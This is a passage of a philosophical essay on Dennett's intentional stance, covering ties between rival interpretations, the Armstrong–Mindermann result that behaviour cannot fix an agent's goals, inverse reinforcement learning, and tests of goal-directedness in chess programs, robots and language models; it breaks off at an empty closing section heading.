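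More data could also break the tie in favour of Brown. A score of seven wins each is weak evidence that the two are evenly matched. That score would occur about 21% of the time if they were, and about 16% of the time if Brown were really going to win three disagreements in five. Over 10,000 predictions they would disagree about 1,400 times, and a score of 840 to 560 would leave little doubt that Brown predicts better. The earlier tie would then have been due to too little evidence, and would not have been a tie in the sense that interests Dennett.

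If the wins follow no pattern, more predictions lengthen both records at the same rate, and we still can't tell whom to follow next time. This is the situation Dennett had in mind. He didn't discuss the fact that combining the interpretations can still give a shorter description. Over 10,000 predictions, naming the winner of every disagreement takes 1,400 bits, but a description that includes both interpretations is still about 400 bits shorter than Brown's alone. This is because the two men's disagreements carry information. When they agree, they are right 93% of the time, and when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. A sensible bettor would therefore keep both interpretations and bet only when they agree. But this only tells us when to be unsure about Ella. We can record the winners only after the event, and neither interpretation has an advantage on the next disputed question.

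Combining interpretations can also go wrong even when each predicts correctly on its own. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* explains that two rival translation manuals can each work alone but can't be used in alternation, because the mixture generally won't fit the facts. Suppose we take the meaning of "blue" from the interpreter who says the emerald speaker uses it to mean green, and the speaker's belief from the interpreter who says he thinks emeralds are blue. We would then expect him not to call emeralds "blue", although both interpreters correctly predicted that he would.

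So a rule like "follow Jones in company and Brown otherwise" may be good for betting without describing beliefs and desires that any one person could have. It is a full interpretation only if something about Ella makes sense of the switch. Perhaps Brown describes her correctly, but she also wants to seem easy-going around other people. If an interpreter can find such a desire, the pattern in the disagreements was already part of her mind, and both men had mistaken it for noise.

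### How common are ties?

Dennett's statements about ties differ. In 1981 he thought that they hardly mattered in practice for human beings. In *Real Patterns* he wrote that one interpretation might eventually win in many cases, but not necessarily in all. By 2018, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was writing that "there can always be a tie for first", and that one interpretation sometimes proves substantially better, but "don't count on it".

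In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan points out that Dennett wavered in a 1990 paper. He wrote in the main text that there *may* be no deeper facts to settle what someone believes, but in a footnote to that sentence he wrote that there *are* none. Quine's arguments, if they succeed, show that translation is always indeterminate, so Dennett could not use them to conclude only that ties sometimes occur. Millikan asked him which claim he meant, and added that the question might have no determinate answer.

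The Ella case shows that a tie is possible and would be stable. It gives no idea of how many real people or machines are like her, because Ella is invented and Dennett stipulated that no pattern runs through her interpreters' wins. "There can always be a tie" is therefore defensible if it means that no general principle rules one out, but much less so if it means that every agent has two best interpretations.

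Dennett had said that the main difference between him and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett was that Bennett thought attributions of mental content could always be highly determinate. Bennett (1993) denied this in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He thought Dennett's case that there is some indeterminacy, and could be a lot, was unanswerable, but wrote that he didn't know or "even suspect" how much there actually is. He also agreed that if no evidence settles whether an animal believes one thing or another, we shouldn't suppose that one answer is right and merely hidden from us. Dennett had drawn the wrong conclusion from Bennett's rejection of Quine's thesis about translation. Bennett thought that sentences can have definite meanings because their parts have separate meanings, while thoughts may still be fairly indefinite.

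Bennett thought interpreters can be more disciplined than Dennett suggested. Suppose a monkey gives a cry and its companions climb the trees. Does it want them to believe there is a leopard nearby, or only to climb? If all we see is climbing, both interpretations fit. But if the companions can use the news of a leopard in several ways, and the monkey also cries when the right response isn't climbing, then only the interpretation that mentions the leopard covers all the cases. So some apparent ties last only as long as we watch one kind of situation. Bennett didn't think this method would remove indeterminacy altogether, and he expected it to explain why attributions often can't be very precise.

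Millikan expects much less indeterminacy than Dennett does, because she thinks what an animal believes and wants depends on what natural selection designed it to do. The history of selection may be vague in places, and we may have lost most of the evidence for it, but lost evidence doesn't make the history indeterminate. She therefore expects indeterminacy to be local. There may be no exact answer to what a particular mechanism is for, but we can't reassign all of an animal's beliefs and desires at once and offset each change with another, as Quine's linguists could with their dictionaries.

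Another argument for the rarity of ties comes from code-breaking. In the chapter on Turing machines cited in his footnote, Dennett had supposed that someone might interpret an infant's activities as proving theorems of arithmetic. The computer scientist John McCarthy objected, in *Comments on Dennett's The Abilities of Men and Machines* (1981), that for cryptographic reasons the probability of this is "incredibly low". Dennett later appealed to the cryptographer's maxim that if you can find one solution to a puzzle, you have found the only one. He allowed exceptions, so he thought a unique solution overwhelmingly likely but not guaranteed.

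The maxim has strong support in cryptography. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, yet some thirty letters of coded English are usually enough to leave only one readable message. A lifetime of behaviour provides far more evidence than thirty letters, so it would be very surprising if an interpretation on which Ella secretly admires everything she seems to hate fit her behaviour as well as Brown's does.

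But the argument works much better against distant rivals than against close ones. Two keys that differ only in swapping *q* and *z* produce the same message until one of those letters turns up. Then one key gives "queen" and the other gives "zueen", and the cryptographer can tell which is right. Ella's interpreters can't rely on this, because they have agreed to tolerate errors and either of them can dismiss "zueen" as one. Allowing an interpretation more mistakes therefore gives it more close rivals.

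This fits the view of David Lewis, who expected any method of interpretation to leave some mild indeterminacy but no radical kind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that if two interpretations met all his requirements perfectly but assigned radically different beliefs and desires, this would only prove that he hadn't yet found all the requirements. Brown and Jones don't differ radically in that sense, because they agree about nearly everything in Ella's mind.

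Two interpretations also don't tie if they differ without conflicting. Brons imagines a woman, Hanako, who believes that her friend John drives a Toyota and knows that it is green. One interpreter may report that she believes John drives a Toyota, and another that she believes he drives a green Toyota. The second report only adds detail, so this isn't a tie. Many of the differences between people's descriptions of one mind are probably like this.

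The remaining pairs of interpretations are close overall but contradict each other in a few places. The cryptographer's argument gives little reason to think such pairs are rare. The contradictions can still be important, since Brown and Jones could agree on a thousand of Ella's beliefs and disagree about whether she wants to live.

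## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a machine's goals from its failings

Two interpreters can agree on everything a machine will do and still disagree about what it wants, just as the two people disagreed about the device with twelve buttons. If a chess program loses every game, one spectator may think it wants to win but plays badly, while another thinks it wants to lose and is good at losing.

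If the program were simply weak, more games would settle the matter. A weak program sometimes beats a beginner, and it usually takes a queen that someone leaves undefended. A program that wanted to lose would instead give its own pieces away and steer even a beginner towards checkmating it, which takes some skill. But even if the program does exactly this, the first spectator can still reply that it wants to win and has an unusual fault that makes it rank the possible moves correctly, then play the one at the bottom of the list. A programmer could cause this fault by typing a minus sign in the wrong place. The two spectators now expect the same move in every position, so more games cannot show which of them is right.

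### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no record of behaviour, however complete, rules out any goal by itself. They were writing about *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a computer tries to work out what people want by watching what they do, but the argument applies equally to a person watching a computer. It needs four definitions:

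- A *policy*, π, gives the agent's action in every possible situation. For a chess program, it is a list of all positions with the move the program would play in each.
- A *reward function*, R, gives a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation, and stands for the agent's goals. For a program that wants to win, it might give 1 to a move that wins the game, −1 to a move that loses it and 0 to the rest.
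- A *planner*, p, turns goals into behaviour. Given a reward function, it returns a policy. It covers everything about the agent except its goals, including its false beliefs, how far ahead it looks and how it goes wrong.
- A planner and a reward function are a *compatible pair* for a policy if together they produce it, that is, if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know the whole policy, including the moves the program would make in positions that never come up. Whatever ambiguity remains is therefore not due to missing behaviour. Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes two lines:

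1. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function we give it.
2. Then p(R) = π.

So the losing program might want to win, to lose or to arrange its pawns in a circle, if its planner is odd enough. We would like to reject the planner in the proof because it ignores the agent's goals altogether, but the behaviour gives us no reason to.

### Why short descriptions don't help

The obvious reason to reject it is that simpler explanations are better. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length, the length of the shortest program that produces a given planner and reward function. They then build three planner-reward pairs that nobody would accept as an account of an agent's mind.

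The first pair joins the *indifferent* planner from the proof, p_π, to a reward function that is zero everywhere. The second joins the *greedy* planner, p_g, to a reward function derived from the policy itself. R_π(s, a) is 1 if a is the action that the agent takes in situation s, and 0 otherwise. The greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so p_g(R_π) = π. The third pair negates both the planner and the reward function of the second. Given any reward function R, the planner −p does what p would do given −R, so −p(R) = p(−R). Therefore −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

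| Pair | What the program wants | How it chooses | Its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | It plays the moves on a fixed list | None |
| (p_g, R_π) | To play exactly the moves it does play | It takes the most rewarding move | None |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid exactly the moves it does play | It takes the least rewarding move | Every move |

These degenerate pairs are strange, but each is at most a few bits longer than whichever compatible pair you consider correct, however complicated the agent is. Running the correct pair's planner on its reward function gives the policy, and a line or two of extra code turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem, as Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix.

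The same method produces the two spectators' descriptions. If (p, R) is compatible with a policy, then so is (−p, −R), because (−p)(−R) = p(R). Reversing both signs turns either description into the other, so neither can be much longer than the other.

How much simpler the unreversed pair is depends on the programming language used to describe it. If a language has a built-in command for finding the largest number in a list, "play the best move" is shorter to write, and if it has one only for the smallest, "play the worst move" is. Small differences in length matter under a strict simplicity rule, because each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the minus signs added 20 bits, the unreversed pair would be about a million times more likely. With the dots, a longer record could outweigh a difference like this. Here both pairs produce the same moves, so the difference stays the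 same however long the record is.

The argument does not make physics impossible, even though physicists also explain events by two things, initial conditions and laws. Someone could always propose an empty starting state with a law that lists everything that ever happens, but physicists can roll the same ball from another height, and a law that only lists one history makes no prediction about the new case. The policy already covers every new case, so the degenerate pairs never fail in this way. To expose them, we would have to change the program's goal, leave its planner alone and see what happens. That requires knowing which part of the program is its goal, which is what the spectators disagree about.

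Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would accept is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify exactly which human habits are biases and how strong each bias is. This is weaker than the rest of their argument, because the shortest way to produce a person's behaviour might be to start from the person's real goals and weaknesses. Even then, the correct pair would only be as short as its rivals, and the reversed pair would still be one of them.

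### Two milder ambiguities

Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish their result from two known problems. One is that different numbers can represent the same goal. A chess program that gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss has the same goal as one that gets 12, 10 and 8. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare such cases to two sentences that mean the same thing, since both sets of numbers express the same order of preference. Davidson had this harmless kind of difference in mind when he compared interpretations to temperature scales.

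The other problem arises when two different goals lead to the same behaviour in the situations we have seen. Suppose a chess program has the usual goal of winning, but also gains nine points whenever it acquires a queen and loses nine whenever it stops having one, including when the game ends. These extra points always add up to −9 over a game, because the program starts with a queen and counts as finishing without one. It therefore plays exactly like a program whose only goal is to win, although its goals seem to include keeping its queen.

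Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula. If an agent in situation s takes action a, we can replace its reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

without changing what it does. Here h is any function that gives a value to each situation, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next situation will be s′, and β is how much the agent discounts later rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the same limit for an agent that we assume to be nearly optimal.

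More varied behaviour can solve this problem. The nine-point penalty applies to moves that expose the queen to an opponent who will take it. If a new opponent never takes queens, a program that still applies the penalty to those moves will avoid them, while a program whose only goal is to win will play them whenever they help. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments can identify its rewards up to a constant, assuming we know how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption, and without it no number of environments is enough.

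### What the rationality assumption excludes

Dennett's rationality assumption limits which planners interpreters can use. On the reversed interpretation, an ordinary chess program that usually wins wants to lose, but in every position it plays the move that serves this goal worst. Dennett's method excludes this interpretation because it makes the program as irrational as possible. It also excludes the indifferent planner, whose actions don't depend on its goals. So the theorem doesn't make all attributions equally good for an interpretationist.

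The greedy pair passes this test, since a program that wants only to play the moves it plays is perfectly rational. To exclude it, Dennett needs the further rule that we should attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its purpose and its place in the world. Attributing the reward function R_π to the program breaks this rule, just as attributing to a lectern the desire to stay where it is does. We can write R_π down only if we already know what the program will do.

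The two rules conflict for the program that always loses. If its actions should suit its goals, it wants to lose, but if its goals should suit its purpose, and its programmer built it to win, it wants to win. Most of us would say that a weak program wants to win, because that helps us predict moves such as taking a free queen. But when a program loses with perfect skill, we predict its moves by working out how best to lose. A spectator who insists that it wants to win has to do the same calculation and then call the moves mistakes. Dennett's method seems to favour saying that it wants to lose, though its programmer would probably call it broken.

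Successful predictions don't show that the rationality assumption is correct, because the reversed pair makes the same predictions. Armstrong concludes in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that an agent's preferences are an interpretation we adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the world. He thinks people agree about one another's preferences because evolution gave them all the same way of interpreting each other. He adds that a superintelligent AI that predicted human behaviour perfectly could conclude that humans are fully rational, and "would not be wrong".

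A commenter called Veedrac replied that this confuses preferences with the numbers we use to describe them. We could assign lower numbers to higher temperatures, and a preference for simplicity wouldn't stop us, but some things would still be objectively hotter than others. Anders Celsius's original scale did this, with water boiling at 0 and freezing at 100. Veedrac's reply is a good one as far as prediction goes. "It wants to lose and always does the opposite of what it wants" may likewise just be an awkward way of describing a program that wants to win. An interpretationist can add that "want" means what an agent tends to bring about, so the awkward description misuses the word.

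But prediction isn't the only reason to attribute wants to an agent. Armstrong points out that we may also want to know its preferences in order to satisfy them. Someone who accepted the reversed description of the winning program, and wished it well, would try to make it lose. So it matters that the rule "assume that agents mostly do what serves their goals" comes from the interpreter rather than from watching chess programs. The rule is reasonable, and perhaps nobody could attribute goals without it.

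### A limitation or a narrower goal

The rationality assumption helps less when a system is only partly rational. Imagine a program that always plays the move that will leave it with the most valuable pieces three moves later. It wins 70 games out of 100 and loses most of the others to slow attacks. One spectator thinks it wants to win but judges its chances crudely, by counting pieces three moves ahead. Another thinks it wants only to be ahead in pieces three moves from now, and that it works out perfectly how to do this.

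These interpretations predict the same move in every position, and neither is absurd. On the first, the program has the goal its designers intended but is short-sighted. On the second, it is fully rational but has a narrower goal. Dennett's rules give reasons for both, as they did for the losing program, and they don't specify how much irrationality we should accept in return for a more natural goal. The remaining rival interpretations often differ in this way, with one interpreter describing as a limitation what the other describes as a goal.

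Human behaviour contains similar cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which people were asked to think about the last digits of their social security number, and those digits then affected how much they would pay for goods. We call this a bias, but we call it a preference when someone pays more for better-tasting chocolate. Both the digits and the taste can raise the price a person will pay. We judge that taste is a good reason to pay more and a social security number isn't, but we can't learn that from the prices alone.

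Such judgements also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller that found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Two interpreters can therefore follow the rationality assumption and still disagree about which actions are mistakes.

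### What we must assume to identify a goal

Researchers do infer goals from behaviour, and Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned travellers' preferences between routes from 110 million trips. They can do this because they assume a particular planner. A common choice is an agent that usually takes the best action and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. For two actions a and b in the same situation, the assumption is

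log [π(a) / π(b)] = [Q(a) − Q(b)] / σ

where π(a) is now the probability of taking action a, Q(a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, and σ measures how careless the agent is. Suppose a program plays one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The left-hand side is log 9, about 2.2. If σ is 1, the first move is worth 2.2 more to the program than the second, and if σ is 2, it is worth 4.4 more. The same moves could come from a careful program that cares a little or a careless one that cares a lot.

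*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this trade-off is exact. An observer who is wrong about an agent's carelessness infers a reward that is off only by a constant factor. The method excludes agents that never err, because the pattern of mistakes reveals how much each option matters. It excludes the reversed pair only by taking σ to be positive, that is, by assuming that the agent prefers what it does more often. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring will fit some reward. If the assumed planner is wrong, though, that reward may not be the agent's own.

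We can also assume the goal and infer the rest. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues, who worked out what professional tennis players believe about their serves, such as how a serve's direction affects their chance of winning the game. This was possible because the researchers could take for granted that the players wanted to win, and because they made some assumptions about the form of the beliefs.

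Even a known goal doesn't always reveal an agent's beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that aims for the best results and knows exactly how two treatments affect its current patients. They then ask what it would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. They describe two sets of beliefs about how the treatments work. The success rates below follow from their equations:

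| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients, on either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, on the first set | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, on the second set | 80% | 40% |

The AI gives current patients treatment 1 whichever beliefs it has, so we can't tell from those choices what it will give new patients. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out at least one choice in a new situation. Ruling one out is easier if that situation was already common among the old ones. This ambiguity is much milder than the one about the chess program's goals, because we could let the AI treat some new patients and see what it gives them.

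Other proposals try to learn the planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends watching an agent on tasks where we already know its goal, to learn how its behaviour relates to its goals. If the losing program also played draughts, and we knew that it wanted to win, we could see whether it picks the worst moves there too. But we would need to know its goal at draughts already, and to assume that it has the same faults in both games. A proposal in *reward learning summary* is to consider a planner more probable the better it does, on average, with randomly chosen goals. This counts heavily against planners that ignore their goals or work against them. However, a perfect planner would score best, and it is compatible with any behaviour if we pair it with the reward function R_π. Unless we also favour natural goals, we would therefore conclude that the agent wanted to make every blunder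 it made.

Looking inside the agent would help only if we knew what its internal quantities represent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand, three kings and two tens. Only four tens would beat her, but Bob is betting as if he had them. She calls his bet. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may be in love with him, believe his confidence and want him to win. Her algorithm could show which. If she wants his money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. If she wants him to win, it estimates the chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But a brain has no labels, and even a labelled algorithm shows her motive only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is that.

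Research on language models has the same difficulty, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that their goals are harder to guess than an animal's. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for signs of a goal in a model's internal activity, partly because the usual assumptions about planners probably don't hold for such agents. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that the results depend on what we take the internal states to mean, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

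That conclusion is too strong for a chess program, because its programmer can find the misplaced minus sign. If the sign is in the code that scores positions, the program seems to want to lose, and if it is in the code that picks a move from the scores, the program seems to want to win but choose badly. But this reading also assumes that the scores represent the program's goal, and the program would play the same moves in either case.

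## When an attribution is mistaken by the interpretationist's own standard

An interpretationist can be wrong about what a machine wants, even if any goal fits any behaviour once we allow an odd enough planner. Dennett argued that two interpretations of Ella could tie, but he added right afterwards that there is "plenty of leverage" for refuting particular ones. An attribution fails if a plain description of the mechanism predicts just as well, or if it goes beyond what the system's behaviour supports. It also fails if it can be kept only by adding more and more excuses, if an equally simple rival predicts better, or if it breaks down in situations that nobody has tried yet.

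### When the mechanism explains as much

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works its way round a living room with the wall on its left, and turns left or right whenever it bumps into something. Its owner notices that it usually turns away from the cat, and says it wants to keep away from the cat. An engineer says it just turns right when it bumps into things. The cat's basket is against the wall, so a right turn usually takes the robot away from the cat.

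Suppose we record 2,000 turns and each description takes 200 bits to state. The efficient code for exceptions that we used for the dots then gives these totals:

| Description | Wrong turns | Bits for the exceptions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain list of the turns | None | None | 2,000 |
| It wants to keep away from the cat | 500 | 1,623 | 1,823 |
| It wants to be in the middle of the room | 200 | 938 | 1,138 |
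| It turns right when it bumps into something | 60 | 389 | 589 |

The owner's description is right three times out of four and slightly shorter than the list, so by Dennett's criterion it describes a real pattern. But the intentional stance is also supposed to let us predict what we couldn't easily predict otherwise, and here a rule that anyone can follow predicts much better.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a general test. They describe a system as a *device* by giving a rule that turns its inputs into outputs, and as an *agent* by giving a goal that its outputs serve. The test starts with even odds between the two descriptions, then updates the odds according to how probable each description makes the observed behaviour. As before, each bit that one description saves doubles the odds in its favour.

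They tried the test on a simulated object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the object could react only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. That still allows about 280 trillion different rules. As an agent, it wanted one of the balloons and usually took a best route there. The test averaged over all the rules on one side, and over all the goals and rates of error on the other. The paper gives its scores in natural logarithms, which the table converts into bits:

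| What the object did | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

Each step goes in one of four directions, so a plain list of the 25 circling steps takes 50 bits. Describing the steps by saying that the object wants a balloon takes more than 50 bits, so it is a worse account of the circling than the list. The object that went straight to the magenta balloon is about 940 times more likely to be an agent than a device, assuming it is one or the other. Even the slow route to the blue balloon is better explained by a goal, because an object that only reacted to nearby cells would rarely get there.

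Description length alone can give the wrong answer for a chess program, though. A typical position allows about thirty legal moves, so recording the program's choice takes about 5 bits. Dennett guessed that perhaps half a dozen of these moves have any merit. If we assume the program wants to win and nearly always plays one of the six, we need only about 2.6 bits. The program's code might take 800,000 bits, but it predicts every move exactly. After about 310,000 moves, or some 7,700 games, the code is the shorter description, even though nobody could use it to work out a move by hand.

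Orseau and colleagues point out the general problem that a device description can always include a program for pursuing goals, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. They suggest penalizing descriptions for computing time as well as length. But the time their agents spend planning isn't counted, so almost anything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for stating a goal. These adjustments are reasonable, but someone has to choose them.

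*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also builds a measure on Dennett's idea, but it compares a goal with chance instead of with a mechanism. In its example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Someone guessing at random lacks 1 bit of information about each choice. Someone who assumes that the mouse wants cheese, and is right 80% of the time, lacks only 0.72 bits, so the mouse scores 0.28. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1.

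A thermostat that always switched at the right moment would also get the maximum score, so a high score doesn't show that we need to mention goals. Nor does it show which goal the system has. MacDermott and colleagues note that a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score the same, because the score reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident. On this measure, the chess program that always loses is as strongly directed at winning as one that always wins.

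If an attribution is worth making only when nobody can easily predict the system another way, a machine's wants seem to depend on how clever its observers are. Dennett took up a version of this worry from Robert Nozick. Martians who could predict everything we do from physics, as an engineer can predict a thermostat, would gain no predictive power by treating us as believers. Dennett replied that Martians who didn't treat us as believers would still miss something objective. They could predict every finger movement a stockbroker makes when he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and Martians who didn't notice this would have missed a real pattern.

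The same idea applies to the machines. If we put a cushion in the cat's basket, the robot turns exactly as before, so "it wants to avoid the cat" describes nothing that the bump rule doesn't. By contrast, many chess programs with entirely different code will take an undefended queen, and "it wants to win" covers them all.

### When the content is too rich

Dennett first granted a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He then decided that this was too generous, since a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism, attached to different equipment, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So the most we should say is that it believes "the A is too F or G", where the letters stand for whatever we have connected it to.

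Suppose someone holds a candle under the thermostat in a freezing room and the boiler shuts off. Saying that the thermostat falsely believes the room is warm predicts nothing beyond the boiler shutting off when the sensor gets hot. A person with that false belief could discover the mistake by noticing frost on the window, but the thermostat has no other way to detect that the room is cold.

Frankish adopts Dennett's rule that we should attribute no richer or more specific content than we need for prediction, and he uses the same approach to argue that language models have no desire to communicate. The rule also counts against a spectator's claim that a chess program hopes to humiliate its opponent. Dennett held that a system believes something if that belief occurs "in the best (most predictive) interpretation" of it. Attributing the hope changes no prediction, so the best interpretation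 excludes it only if that interpretation must also be economical. If so, the spectator's claim is false, not just unnecessary.

Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat. We give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, the device could be controlling fewer other things, and it would no longer work if we connected it to a train. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though Dennett thought this could never be so in principle. We can then say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

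This seems right about what a system's beliefs are about, but it doesn't settle exactly which beliefs the system has. Brown and Jones agree that Ella's beliefs are about things such as guns and steak, but they still attribute different beliefs to her.

Even with people, it is often hard to say how specific an attributed desire should be. In an example of Dennett's, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many, but the customer has no particular number in mind. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises similar questions about the mouse, such as whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can test many of these possibilities, for example by swapping one piece of cheese for another and seeing whether the mouse still goes for it. If no test would distinguish two goals, we should attribute the less specific one.

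### When it survives only on excuses

Dennett described the story about Ella and the chocolates as a "Pickwickian explosion". In Dickens's *The Pickwick Papers*, a man who has called Mr Pickwick a humbug explains that he meant the word only in its Pickwickian sense, not its usual one. Someone defending a failing interpretation similarly has to attribute strange beliefs and desires, and each strange belief needs another to explain it.

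The robot's owner could explain away its wrong turns in this way. When the robot heads straight for the cat, she says that it hasn't noticed the cat, or that it is feeling brave today. Suppose she has only eight excuses and uses one for each of the 500 wrong turns. Recording which excuse she chose takes 3 bits each time, so the excuses add 1,500 bits. Her description now takes 3,323 bits, far more than the list of turns, and it predicts no better than before. As with the chocolates, admitting the errors takes fewer bits than excusing them.

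Some excuses are true, however, and we can check them separately. One is that a system wanted to do something but couldn't. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its capabilities towards its given goal. They measure the capabilities individually, then work out how well a model with those capabilities could do on a task that combines them. If a model does worse than that, lack of ability doesn't explain the shortfall. Most of the models they tested from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI fell short.

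Another excuse is that the system had the facts wrong. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines this for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, moving through mazes it could see in full. The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct a map of each maze from the model's internal activity. About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. This gives the excuse some support, but some of the matches were probably luck, because two of the four directions are often equally good in an open maze. Over all its moves, the model followed a best route about 82% of the time on the map and about 87% in the real maze.

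### When a rival predicts better

The robot's owner should give up her view even if nobody knew how the robot worked. The claim that it wants to be in the middle of the room is as simple as hers, but it is wrong 200 times instead of 500 and saves 685 bits. So we can refute one intentional interpretation by comparing it with a better one.

Whether an object is better described as an agent or a device can depend on which descriptions we compare. In one of Orseau and colleagues' experiments, an object headed towards a magenta balloon, then turned away before reaching it and went to a green one. Its path takes about 133 bits to describe if it wanted a single balloon all along, and 93 if we treat it as a device, so the device description seems better. But if we allow that an agent may occasionally change its goal, the path takes only 44 bits, including those needed to describe the change. Showing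 that a machine doesn't have one particular goal therefore doesn't show that it has none.

### When it fails in new situations

Suppose we move the cat's basket to the middle of the room. If the robot wanted to avoid the cat, it would start turning towards the wall. Instead it keeps turning right, now towards the cat. If we turn the robot round so that the wall is on its right, it will turn into the wall, so it is also a mistake to attribute to it a wish to be in the middle of the room.

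The owner's attribution was already mistaken before anyone moved the basket. For an interpretationist like Frankish, having a desire means being disposed to act in suitable ways across a wide range of situations, including ones that never arise. An over-attribution can therefore fit all the evidence so far and still be false. That evidence underdetermines whether the attribution is true, but its truth is not indeterminate, because there is a fact about whether the disposition exists.

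GPT-OSS-20B passed one test of this kind and partly failed another. When researchers rotated and reflected its mazes and swapped the start with the goal, they found no significant difference in how well it did, so it wasn't just favouring one direction. But when they put a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of the moves that took it off the best route were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which passed a key, it collected the key 67% of the time. The claim that it wants only to reach the goal square therefore needs correcting. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* suggests that it may have learned in training that keys mean progress in games.

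MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure covers only the situations a system actually meets. One of their simulated agents was rewarded for reaching any of several neighbouring squares. It always headed for the nearest ones, so the measure gave a higher score to the goal of reaching just those than to the goal of reaching any rewarded square. If we blocked the nearest squares and the agent went to the others, we would know the narrower goal was wrong. They suggest that a system's true goals may be the ones that still predict its behaviour well when conditions change. But we can always change another condition, so it is easier to refute an attribution this way than to confirm one.

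### More than agreement among interpreters

The philosopher Richard Rorty, as Dennett understood him, would not have been impressed by this. Dennett took Rorty to hold that the pattern we see in people's beliefs and desires exists only in the eyes of the beholders. On this view, we might just be persuading each other that we succeed in predicting one another, like players encouraging one another to believe in their game.

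Dennett replied by comparing this success with astrology. Astrologers also have an elaborate system, and their followers agree that they see its patterns in events. But nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, "only by selling the patterns to others". He had written in 1981 that an astrologer's prediction comes true either by luck or because it is so vague that almost anything would confirm it. If astrology did work for some people, we could call them "astrological systems", but as far as Dennett knew there were none. Similarly, a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart shows where the hazards are.

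Rorty could reply that people who bet on beliefs also have to agree on who has won. If the only evidence that Ella was jealous is that everyone calls her jealous, their agreement still settles the bet. That is a fair point about some predictions, but not about predictions of turns, chess moves or orders for steak, which people can record in the same way even if they disagree about the mind in question.

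The comparison with astrology separates patterns from illusions, but it doesn't pick out the best description. The robot's owner predicts its turns better than chance. If she bet a pound on each turn at even odds against someone tossing a coin, she would gain 50p a turn on average. But if she bet against the engineer whenever they disagreed, she would lose an average of 22p for every turn the robot made. She would lose just as much if her whole family agreed with her about the cat.

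### What the tests leave open

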